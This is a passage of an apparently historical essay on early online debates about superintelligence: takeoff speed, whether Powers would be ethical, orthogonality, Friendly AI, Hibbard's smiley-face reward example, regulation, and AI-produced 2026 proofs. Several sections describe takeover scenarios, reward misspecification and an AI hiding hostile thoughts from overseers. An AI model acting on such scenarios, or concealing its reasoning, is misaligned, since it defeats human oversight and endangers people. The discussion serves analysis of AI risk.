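Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, broke the feedback into three steps. Better AI does more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thought METR's results were strong evidence for the first step, since a moderate improvement in the models had greatly increased useful labour. He learned less from them about the second. A doubling of progress rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large speed-up, but the shortage could still appear later. He concluded that AI would probably automate its own research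 sooner than he had thought, but that an intelligence explosion was "far from inevitable".

Cotra was more alarmed, and wrote that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. But a single year of doubled progress is compatible with very different futures. If the rate stays where it is, each year will bring two years' worth of progress at the old pace. If the rate instead doubles again after every two years' worth, the next steps will take one year, six months, three months and so on, and progress will become infinite after two years. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but that is a forecast. To distinguish the two futures, METR would have to measure the rate again to see whether it had kept rising, and find out whether AI or additional computing power was responsible.

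## How the debates described the danger

A fast takeoff would leave people little time to correct mistakes, but whether it would hurt anyone depends on what the superintelligence tries to do. In December 1996 Yudkowsky was sure it would do the right thing. He argued this in the same message where he told Sullivan that human brains could not comprehend the Powers' thoughts.

### The argument that Powers would be ethical

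Earlier that day, Sullivan had asked whose values would count. He placed an almost infinite value on his own life and a rather low value on the lives of a million strangers, who presumably felt the same about him. The arrival of Powers wouldn't change how much he valued his life, but he wondered how much they would value it, adding that to him the meaning of a chicken's life was to feed him.

Yudkowsky answered that evening with an argument that has five steps:

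1. An intelligent mind checks whether its goals are justified. Someone crossing the room for a tissue should stop if there is one within reach.
2. Most goals serve further goals, and the chain usually ends in goals that evolution or upbringing supplied without justification.
3. A mind that questions all its goals will therefore look for one that justifies itself. Yudkowsky called this the Meaning of Life and compared it to the First Cause, the supposed uncaused beginning of everything.
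4. A self-justifying goal would not depend on who was considering it, so it would apply to every mind.
5. A Power would find this goal and follow it, so it would be ethical.

He hedged the last step, which works only if the Meaning can override the goals a Power already has. For this reason, he warned that anything like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people, might backfire badly. He also said that if there were no Meaning to find, then "ethically speaking" he didn't care if people got "ground up for spare atoms".

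Sullivan replied, "I care." He expected no answer to the question of life's meaning. He remained "highly unconvinced", pointing out that Yudkowsky did not know what the Meaning was but assumed that a Power that found it would be ethical.

Sullivan was right to doubt the argument. The tissue example shows how a mind can test a goal against a deeper one, in this case relieving an itch. A mind can't test its deepest goal this way, because there is no deeper goal to test it against. A self-justifying goal may not exist, and a mind that found one might not care about it. Even a Power that obeyed an objective morality would spare us only if that morality favoured human lives.

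The prediction also fits badly with the rest of Yudkowsky's message. If Powers think in concepts no human brain can hold, it is hard to see how a human could be confident about what they would conclude about one of the hardest questions in philosophy.

### Bostrom's objection

Two years later Yudkowsky was arguing that nobody knew what the objective morality was, so people should create minds that could find out. Bostrom answered that probably everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. If people already know some simple moral truths, one may be that those now alive should get the chance to survive, and then pursuing a Singularity whatever the consequences is no longer the obvious choice. Bostrom thought it would be right to wait a year if the delay would greatly improve everyone's chances.

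He also distinguished knowing what is good from wanting to do it. Some very intelligent people are wicked, and he saw no reason why wickedness should become impossible above some level of intelligence. He therefore wanted to give superintelligences strong moral drives and a morality in which human survival mattered greatly.

Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He asked what would happen if the programmers got the values wrong, or if two values conflicted. Somebody would have to define "human", and an AI with too rigid a definition might keep people alive for trillions of years while forbidding them to move into a computer or even relieve their boredom. He wanted an AI that looked for correct answers, and he thought that making sure it was kind to humans would be immoral. He thought the dangers of AI came mainly from programmers who imposed their own values on it. In February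 1999 he told the list that he would not let "selfish, badly programmed" AIs wipe out humanity, since humans might turn out to have intrinsic moral value.

Bostrom (1998) admitted that getting an AI's values wrong might be fatal, but he thought that safeguards could reduce the risk. For example, the AI's moral system could let humans or their descendants overrule its other laws by democratic decision. He also argued that sparing humans made sense even on Yudkowsky's view, because the universe has plenty of resources and destroying humanity would be a catastrophe if human life turned out to have great moral value. When Clark objected that nobody can outsmart a vastly more intelligent mind, Bostrom agreed that coercion was the wrong approach. He wanted to choose values that would leave the AI with no wish to hurt anyone.

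In March 1999 Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued about the first step of the 1996 argument. Bostrom thought that people rationally change a value only by appealing to a more fundamental one, so they never deliberately change their most fundamental values. Yudkowsky said people do this whenever they change religion. Religious conversion shows that deep values can change, but it doesn't help his case much, because converts move between religions in every direction and don't converge on one.

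Bostrom later turned his objection into a general claim, the orthogonality thesis of 2012. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics 1* describes it as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, if a programmer reverses the sign of the scores a chess program gives to positions, the program will search just as deeply for ways to lose. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, so it does not show that a dangerous one is likely.

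### As fast as possible

If a superintelligence is bound to be ethical, the main danger is that something else destroys humanity first. Yudkowsky accordingly started the Singularitarian list in 1999 to reach the Singularity "as fast as possible". He hoped to attract Internet tycoons and was willing to relax the entry standards for "any random millionaire" who might be interested. The rules excluded discussion of philosophy, ethics, and whether a future was desirable in principle. Members could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal, but had to take any longer discussion back to the Extropians.

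*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) sets out the strategy in full. It names nanotechnology, the engineering of tiny machines that can build things atom by atom, as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. The plan was to build AI first so that it could prevent this. Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target date and preferred 2005. He wanted thousands of volunteers and companies to develop the AI's core as open-source software. He also wanted supporters to oppose any attempt to regulate AI and to evade any regulations that passed, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China. That December he told the Extropians that the purpose of AI was to end human history "before it gets ugly". He wrote that nobody could know what the AIs would do next, but that it was probably better than the alternative.

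The plan makes sense only if an AI built in a hurry is much less likely than nanotechnology to kill everyone. Yudkowsky thought AI was safer because he believed that greater intelligence brings greater morality, which Sullivan and Bostrom had already disputed. According to MIRI (2024), he and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) in 2000 to accelerate AI, on the same assumption.

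### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of blog posts in September 2008. In one of them, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he reconstructed a version of his old argument that he dated to 1997. Let *p* be the probability that life has meaning, and *d* the amount by which building a superintelligence is better than not building one if it does. If life has no meaning, no outcome is better than any other, so the difference is zero. The expected advantage of building is therefore *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × 0. This is positive whenever *d* is positive, however small *p* is, so he felt entitled to ignore the possibility that life is meaningless.

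In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky recalled wondering in 2000 whether some people, probably including the institute's funder, Brian Atkins, might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. The flaw seemed small, but Yudkowsky was a perfectionist, so he began to work out a fallback morality that programmers could write into an AI. Sullivan had raised the same objection in 1996.

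*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a document of nearly 300 pages, treated good goals as something programmers had to design. It divided the problem into three parts. Friendship content is the set of right decisions, acquisition is the ability to learn them, and structure is what makes the AI want to learn them. Yudkowsky thought structure was the part specific to Friendly AI. Programmers were almost certain to make mistakes about content, so he wanted an AI that would help correct those mistakes.

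He also distinguished caution in forecasting from caution in engineering. The planners of a toll bridge should assume half the expected traffic when they estimate revenue, but ten times the expected traffic, mostly heavy lorries, when they decide how strong to make it. For AI the two kinds of caution look like this:

| | Cautious forecast | Cautious design assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time from human level to superintelligence | Months or years | Weeks or hours |
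| The AI's power | It needs human cooperation to survive | It has its own advanced nanotechnology |
| Changes to its mind | Minor | Drastic |
| Mistakes | Someone can switch off the first version | No unrecoverable mistake is acceptable |

Designing for the harsher assumptions is sensible, because a design that works under them should also work if events turn out to be milder. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this approach can make the problem too hard to solve. He still opposed regulation.

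Yudkowsky did not give up the old view with *Creating Friendly AI*. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky 2000, revised April 2001), he still called it "probably true" that superintelligent meant super-ethical. He wrote that if superintelligences had no use for people and broke them up into spare atoms, the superintelligences might be right. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, another of the 2008 posts, he treated Friendly AI in 2001 as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". Having a backup made it easier for him to doubt the main plan, so he could admit a 10% chance of being wrong, then 20%.

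In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he dated the final break to some time after 2002. While working on a science-fiction story, he had imagined a physical effect that forced the future into a narrow range of outcomes without thinking. This let him describe intelligence without referring to wisdom. A powerful enough process would steer the world towards whatever outcome it was set up to produce, whether or not that outcome was good. He concluded that his 1997 design would have killed everyone. It would have turned everything it could reach into generic tools, such as stored energy and computers with no programs to run, presumably because a machine still looking for its purpose can always use more resources.

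The dates are approximate. Yudkowsky said he was unsure even of the order of events, and a commenter remembered most of it happening about a year earlier. MIRI dates its own shift to around 2003. Yudkowsky may also have remembered the change as sharper than it was. He wrote in 2008 that he had once assumed AI could not be dangerous, but in messages from 1998 and 1999 he had worried about badly programmed AIs. By 2008 he was warning others about his old mistake. *No Universally Compelling Arguments* criticises people who hope for a moral principle that any AI "Must Inevitably Conclude".

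### Hibbard and the smiley faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted to give an AI good values through reinforcement learning instead, in which a system tries different actions and learns to repeat those that bring a reward. In a 2001 article he proposed rewarding a superintelligence for human happiness, which it would recognise from faces, voices and body language.

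In May 2003 Hibbard argued on the SL4 mailing list that using human happiness to guide an AI's learning had an advantage over the Singularity Institute's approach. He said an AI can't understand a goal expressed in words, such as friendliness, until it has connected the words to experience. But it needs some values to learn from experience in the first place, and he said the institute had not specified them. He expected machines to be able to recognise smiles soon, so happiness could guide the AI's learning from the start.

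In a 2006 draft paper, Yudkowsky used the proposal as an example of failure. He suggested that an AI with this reward might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard thought the scenario contradicted itself, because a machine clever enough to take over the galaxy would surely be able to tell a smiley face from a human. He accused Yudkowsky of a "preference for drama over reason", a remark Yudkowsky quoted in *Magical Categories*.

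Yudkowsky agreed that the AI could easily tell the two apart. The issue was which group it would put the smiley faces in. He used a well-known story about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks happened to show cloudy days and the others sunny ones, so the network learned to detect clouds. (The story may be a legend, since nobody seems to have found a record of the experiment, but it describes a real kind of error.)

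He then listed training examples in which three human smiles counted as good and twelve other things, including dogs, cats and boats, counted as bad. Later the AI encounters 18 new things, among them two human smiles and three smiley faces. It could count only the human smiles as good, or the smiley faces too. There are 2<sup>18</sup>, or 262,144, ways to sort the new things into two groups, all consistent with the training examples, so the AI's choice among them must depend on how it learns.

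Hibbard answered that people also learn from limited examples, yet agree well enough to understand each other. By 2004 he had revised his plan so that the AI would keep learning what counts as happiness, with human agreement as the reward. Nearly everyone agrees that a smiley face is not a human, he reasoned, so the AI would learn this too. Yudkowsky thought the revised plan had the same kind of problem, since the AI might now build microscopic speakers that played "Yes! Good job!"

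Hibbard was right that a dangerously capable AI would probably know what people mean by happiness. But Bostrom's distinction between knowing and wanting applies here. A machine rewarded for producing smiley faces can know that nobody intended this and still make them. Yudkowsky showed only that the examples don't rule out a bad outcome. Experiments are needed to determine whether real learning systems tend to pick up the categories people intend, and neither man had experimental evidence in 2006.

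Yudkowsky himself had been more hopeful in 2001. *Creating Friendly AI* discusses an AI that converts the solar system into computers to solve the Riemann hypothesis, killing everyone. He argued that everyone who hears this story recognises the behaviour as unfriendly, and that an AI which fully understood how people make such judgments might need no special restrictions. Hibbard's appeal to human consensus is quite similar to this argument. In 2006 Yudkowsky said he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct.

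Hibbard's later conditions show how hard it is to specify even a simple-sounding goal. He wanted the AI to average people's happiness, so that it would have no reason to increase the population. He also wanted it to count the dead as maximally unhappy. Suppose two people score 8 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, for an average of 5. If the AI kills the unhappy one and the dead don't count, the average rises to 8. If the dead count as 0, it falls to 4. Counting the dead removes the motive for murder, but it also gives the AI a reason to keep treating a dying patient who wants to stop.

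### The case for regulation

Hibbard also disagreed with most of SL4 about politics. In his 2003 message he listed three policies: ban AI, leave it alone, or regulate it. He thought a ban would fail because people wanted the benefits and nobody could stop every outlaw project. He put the probability of an unsafe AI without regulation close to 1, because wealthy institutions would cut corners for their own advantage.

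Some critics said that officials were too stupid to understand AI designs. Hibbard replied that the government had employed the scientists of the Manhattan Project, and that designers would have to prove their case to the regulators. Others feared that rules would slow down the careful projects and let a reckless one win. Hibbard expected the reckless one to lose more time by hiding its computers and staff, while the government could spend enormous sums on a safe project of its own. He had no good answer for countries that refused to regulate, which he called "a disturbing problem", but he hoped that democracies would cooperate better by then.

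Hibbard's case depended on a soft takeoff. He expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, which would give the public time to become frightened and politicians time to act. He wanted regulation to wait for a breakthrough because he thought rules would be counterproductive while AI research was so far from real intelligence. In a hard takeoff lasting hours, regulation delayed until then would come too late.

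He was right about the public reaction. MIRI reports that people and policymakers took the risk of extinction much more seriously after ChatGPT appeared, and that the US Senate majority leader opened a forum in 2023 by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI's founder once planned to evade regulation, but the organisation now seeks an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

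On SL4, some members came to doubt that anyone could define Friendliness. In October 2009 Matt Mahoney estimated that a full definition would take 10<sup>17</sup> bits, or about 12,500 terabytes, because it would have to include what 10 billion people want, and each of them knows about 10 million bits that nobody else does. A member called Luke replied that if the task was impossible, they had better accept it quickly and decide how to spend the time they had left.

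The number is less discouraging than it looks, because nobody has to write the definition down if an AI can learn it from people. This is why *Creating Friendly AI* separated acquisition from content. Mahoney objected to testing by asking how anyone would know that the system wasn't lying, and that objection is harder to answer.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who wrote about the Extropians in 2000, had called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years. But Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, complained that he had never found a clear argument for the institute's main warning, which went well beyond saying that advanced AI was risky. He therefore put one together himself:

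- Somebody builds an advanced AI whose design is not provably Friendly.
- The AI will probably have a hard takeoff.
- The resulting superintelligence will probably have one of the great majority of possible mind designs that don't fit human values well enough to keep people happy, or keep them around.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so a near miss is not good enough.

Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from these premises, but he did not accept them. Rejecting just one premise would weaken the argument considerably. Even if the hard takeoff and the bad design are each 70% likely, the chance of both is only 49%.

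The premise about mind designs is the weakest. Engineers don't choose designs at random, so the proportion of possible minds that would be dangerous is weak evidence about whether the one they build will be. Most cars drive, even though most ways of putting car parts together would produce something that doesn't. Defenders of the Scary Idea can answer that car makers crash their prototypes and fix them, while a hard takeoff might allow only one attempt. Much therefore depends on takeoff speed. Goertzel himself had told SL4 in 2003 that he expected a "semi-hard" takeoff, which he did not find very reassuring.

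### Comprehensible and still dangerous

None of Goertzel's premises requires the AI to be incomprehensible. Sullivan's FreeCell player, which turns the Earth into a brain to win one hand, is a good example. Sullivan chose game number 11,982, the only one of the 32,000 numbered games in Microsoft's original version that nobody has ever won. Exhaustive computer searches have since found no solution. Anyone can understand the player's goal and method, but that understanding would not protect the people on Earth.

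In 1996 Yudkowsky felt safe with superintelligent Powers he thought incomprehensible, while Sullivan was worried. Both positions were consistent, because a mind's goals don't depend on whether humans can follow its reasoning.

Egan was dismissive of warnings about dangerous AI. When LessWrong readers discussed his views, one replied that even if no mind can have thoughts beyond human understanding, AIs could think millions of times faster than people. They could also copy themselves instead of spending years on training, coordinate better than any human organisation, and match the best human ability in every field. A mind a million times faster does a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. If the number of copies doubled every day, one AI would become more than a billion in 30 days. The reader added that human societies have gained decisive advantages over others through technology alone, even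 though both sides had the same kind of brain.

This reply is strong because most of the danger remains even if the universality claim is true. It doesn't show that AIs will get these advantages or use them against people. The supply of computers and electricity would limit the number of copies, for example, and copies with different goals might not cooperate.

The universality claim matters more for supervision. Hibbard expected safe AIs to design successors that human regulators could not understand, and he relied on other safe AIs to check the designs. If Sullivan and Corbin were right, people could in principle do this themselves, but they would be far too slow to keep up. They would also need to see an AI's real reasoning, and *Creating Friendly AI* advised designers to assume that an AI could probably hide hostile thoughts if it tried.

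## Experiments and working systems as tests

People could supervise an AI more easily if they could understand ideas they would never have invented. Sullivan had claimed since 1996 that people can understand such ideas, but members of the lists had no experiments to test this. They did have a few examples of machines and organisations that could already do more than any one person.

### Deep Blue and the Boeing 747

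On the Extropians email list in September 1998, Finney defended Vinge's idea that computer simulations would speed up progress. He thought simulations could also be larger and more detailed than anything a human mind can model. He noted that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten world chess champion Garry Kasparov the year before, could look at billions of chess positions "with perfect accuracy".

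Deep Blue's method is easy to understand. It worked through the possible moves, the replies to them and so on, scored the resulting positions with a formula, and chose the move that did best against the strongest defence. It examined about 200 million positions per second. A person scoring one position per second would need more than six years to repeat one second of its search.

So far this fits Sullivan's view that faster minds differ from ours only in degree. But the reasons for a particular move can be harder to understand. A strong player can often find a short explanation, but sometimes the only reason may be that every other move fails somewhere among billions of positions. Anyone can follow that reason, but it won't help them choose a move in the next game.

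Sullivan's own example was the companies that make products like the Boeing 747, and he wrote that as far as superhuman accomplishments go, "the Singularity happened already". A chief executive, for instance, is an ordinary human whose decisions rest on more processing than any human could do. Five days later Sullivan conceded that keeping track of a Pentium Pro chip's design might exceed a human's attention span, "even with the help of lots of paper". The concession is significant because his universality claim relies on paper to make up for the limits of the human mind.

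The 747 is weak evidence that some designs are beyond human understanding, because Boeing's engineers had to divide it into parts that somebody could understand, design, inspect and repair. Yudkowsky's objection to Corbin was about ideas that do not divide into pieces a person can understand. A fair test of that objection needs something that people did not design piece by piece.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

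AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, is a closer test. It started with only the rules of chess and became stronger than any human by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues investigated whether AlphaZero had found ideas that human players lacked, and whether people could learn them. The study appeared in PNAS in 2025.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into thousands of numbers. The researchers selected positions where two versions of the program, one clearly stronger than the other, chose different moves. They compared AlphaZero's chosen line of play with lines its search had explored and rejected. Then they looked for a simple weighting of the numbers that scored the chosen line higher at every step, or lower if the weighting represented something AlphaZero's play avoided. They treated each such weighting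 as a concept.

Few of these concepts reached the human players. The researchers first tried to teach them to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which eliminated 97.6%. They then kept only the concepts that patterns from AlphaZero's games described better than patterns from human games did. This eliminated 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 in every thousand of the original concepts.

Four grandmasters took part, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first tried to solve the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

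| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the diagonal, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to attack it, and then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened the defences around Black's king enough to justify White giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop in one line. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea "clever" and explained how White could use the advanced pawn as a target. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson, and solved two of four new ones afterwards.

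That explanation suggests the player had learned more than which move to copy. But the teaching did not always work. One grandmaster, who was taught a concept about giving up a pawn to gain space, found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but not in a new puzzle afterwards.

The sample was very small: four players, who together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall by luck, all four would have risen one time in sixteen. The new puzzles may also have been easier, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied. They had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied ordinary AlphaZero positions instead. They did make that comparison with the weaker program, which improved much less when it trained on random positions.

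Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". This is reasonable for the concepts the players learned, but the study can't show that it is true of all of AlphaZero's knowledge. Many of the concepts the researchers filtered out were probably familiar or worked in only one position, but others may have been useful and too hard to teach.

The study therefore gives some support to a modest version of the universality claim, that people can learn from examples what generations of players had not discovered. Corbin's version covered most people over 16 and every idea that any mind can understand, so a study of four of the best chess players in the world does not test it.

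### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 2026, AI produced proofs that were harder to learn from. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who called the solution of a famous problem about fluids "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". But a chess program succeeds by winning, whether or not anyone learns from its moves. According to *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026), many mathematicians regard proofs as a proxy for their real goal, human understanding, and an AI can now produce the proof without the understanding.

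Checking a proof means establishing that every step is valid, while following it means seeing why each step comes from earlier ones. Someone who understands a proof can also explain why the approach works and adapt it to a different problem. Experts had understood a human proof of Fermat's Last Theorem long before Anthropic had a computer check it, but the computer check came first for the Riemann hypothesis.

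The Riemann Hypothesis implies that prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as chance would allow. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains this by imagining that each whole number *x* is prime with probability 1/ln *x*. The actual count of primes up to *n* should then differ from the expected count by roughly √*n* at most. Up to a million, the expected count is about 78,627 and the actual count is 78,498. The difference is 129, well below √1,000,000 = 1,000.

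Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct. The communities had confirmed that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted it. They left the explanation of the proof's new ideas to future work.

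On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a shorter version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it also passed all the checks. At ten seconds per line and eight hours a day, reading the original would take about 16 years, and reading the short version less than a month. Most of the original's length was therefore unnecessary for the proof. Length is also a poor measure of difficulty, since the same team's "readable edition" has 300,000 lines, about four times as many as the short version. Formal proofs are usually longer than human ones, and the ratio is called the "de Bruijn factor" (Computational Complexity blog, 2026).

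Alpöge did not fully understand the proof when he released it. He had found the general approach, which adapts the mathematician Sergei Stepanov's older argument about a simpler version of the problem. Stepanov's method puts an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that is zero at every solution, many times over. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions.

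It was hard to find anything like these repeated zeros for the primes. Claude suggested using a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, with each link taking the place of one more repetition. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, the chain would have about √*X* links, or about 1,000 when *X* is a million. Alpöge expected this to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but also saw why it fits, adding, "And yet, what else could it be?"

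Elsewhere, he said he was "out of [his] element". He warned that where Claude was the expert, he was paraphrasing a summary that might make no sense. He expected the argument to become much simpler, and promised to do his best to understand it and explain it to others.

Others began to map the proof's structure at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into 14 components and describes it as one hard estimate followed by two well-understood transformations. The estimate puts an upper limit on a sum over primes throughout certain ranges, such as from 10,000 to a million. Standard analysis then shows that a violation of the hypothesis would eventually push the sum over that limit. Rubinstein wrote a longer guide with the help of three AI systems. Its second version, dated 22 November, has 265 pages and reduces the main inequality to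 13 simpler hypotheses, but does not prove any of them outright. Readers can follow the argument but still have to rely on the Lean code for the hardest part.

### How far mathematicians understand the new proofs

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them. The first two prove that equations for fluid flow can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow develops a singularity in finite time. The Euler proof was readable. The Navier–Stokes proof had a broadly clear strategy but needed to be written up properly. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last. Tao expected it to take some time to digest, though mathematicians could at least ask Alpöge for help.

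A good explanation can speed this up. In September, Buckmaster explained the key ideas of a related fluid proof to Tao over the phone, and Tao (2026) summarised the strategy in a few sentences. The strategy is to add small, rapid ripples to a flow, let the slower parts of the flow amplify them until they dominate, and then repeat the process with new ripples. AI contributed significantly to the proof, but two human mathematicians had developed the strategy, so it was less foreign to Tao than an AI's own idea might have been.

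OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for years. She called the AI's central construction "alien craziness" and could not read the paper without help from an AI.

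Much of her complaint was about the writing. She found large parts of the paper unclear and its citations often irrelevant. The paper also relied on earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results did not rule this out. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model to state what one part of the construction achieved, it assembled the answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. Papers written by humans can have the same faults. She still suspected that a more natural proof might exist, and thought there was "a lot for us to learn from the aliens".

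OpenAI also published little about how its model had found the results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only ten results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. Only 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Tao had complained about such opacity at a congress in July, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). He said a proof could have 100,000 lines that "no one understands", perhaps not even the people who wrote the prompts, and that engineers and physicists can seldom use a result until it reaches the textbooks.

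A short proof can be hard to understand. Yudkowsky argued in 1998 that a superintelligence could write short programs that humans could read but never understand. The mathematical equivalent would be a proof of a few pages that experts could check line by line but never explain. The Riemann proof is not a clear example, because it is so long that people may only need more time to understand it.

The Riemann proof still casts some doubt on the universality claim. Corbin's imaginary mathematician checks every step and keeps notes, but computers checked this proof. Even by Corbin's generous standard, people had not understood it by the end of November. By Sandberg's standard, they would also have to be able to use its ideas. *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026), credited to the AI company Axiom Math, extended the method to a wider family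 of functions nine days after the announcement. This shows that the method can be reused, but not that a human understood it well enough to reuse it.

None of this refutes Sullivan, who allowed people unlimited time. Aaronson expected mathematicians to be satisfied only once they could "explain and distill and reconstruct the ideas for themselves". He thought this would probably take years because humans work "only at biological speeds", which would delay their understanding but not permanently prevent it. Human proofs can also take a long time to read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI and that another mathematician had been reading for months. Within about eight hours of its release, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

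### Why these are imperfect tests

The AI systems behind the 2026 proofs learned mathematics largely from human work. Tao's first impression was that the Riemann proof uses the full power of modern number theory, and he attributed much of AI's success in mathematics to centuries of human definitions and textbooks. An expert who struggles with such a proof will still recognise most of the ideas in it. A mind far beyond ours might use concepts that no human has thought of, which could be much harder to explain.

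People also chose the problems. Mathematicians have understood what the Riemann hypothesis says since 1859, so they know what a proof must establish. In his 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Aaronson recalled Schopenhauer's remark that genius hits a target no one else can see, and wondered whether people would know if an AI had done this. A list of solved problems that people chose can't include such cases.

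AlphaZero avoids the first difficulty because it did not learn from human games. But chess has simple rules and a clear definition of winning, and AlphaZero can only play board games. So the ideas in its play may be easier to teach than those of a mind that far exceeded us at nearly every intellectual task.

Because these conditions favour human understanding, success is only weak evidence that people could understand a superintelligence. Lasting failure would be stronger evidence against the universality claim, especially if many experts had studied a short, well-written proof for decades and still could not explain why it worked. The Riemann proof became public far too recently to provide such evidence.

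AI can also train on problems whose answers a computer can check, whether or not people understand the solutions. Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he says includes making better AI. If he is right, AI could get much better at such tasks while human understanding falls further behind.

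People can use AI to catch up, as Moshkovitz and Rubinstein did, and Sullivan always allowed for explanations from a smarter mind. But they also need to know that the explanation matches the proof. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the written one. A reader could understand all of such a written proof and still not know why the theorem passed Lean's check.

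## How the arguments were received

In April 2010 a member of the everything-list, an email list about the theory that every possible universe exists, argued that a runaway increase in intelligence was impossible. Another member, Jason Resch, replied by imagining people who move their minds into a computer and think a million times faster. He wrote that they would live through 2,700 years in one day. Vinge had used the same figure in 1993, but that is poor evidence that Resch got it from him, because anyone who converts a million days to years gets about 2,700.

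Many ideas from the Extropians list reappeared elsewhere in much the same way. An early message proves only that somebody had the idea by then. To show that it influenced anyone, a historian needs further evidence, such as a quotation, an acknowledgement, or a person who took part in both discussions.

Dai (2010) had started the thread, *everything-list and the Singularity*, by pointing out that the two groups had people in common. When he founded the everything-list, he cited papers by three people who had ties to the Singularity Institute by March 2010: Bostrom was on its advisory board, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber had spoken at its conference, and the physicist Max Tegmark had just joined the board. Many people at the institute had also followed the list for years. We can't tell from this who persuaded whom.

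Bruno Marchal, another member, used universality to argue that the singularity "belongs to the past". He wrote that it happened with the discovery of universal machines that know they are universal, a class in which he included humans and the standard axioms of arithmetic. He distinguished this kind of intelligence from competence, which has no such limit, much as Sullivan had distinguished comprehending from inventing. Marchal relied on theorems about machine learning, so he may well have reached the distinction independently. But his definition makes a set of axioms as intelligent as a person, so it is of little use in understanding the minds that worried Vinge.

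Resch persuaded the original doubter, who posted as Skeletori, that events could speed up enormously. Skeletori added that he would have to define how to measure intelligence before he could talk about its growth.

### Histories by members and readers

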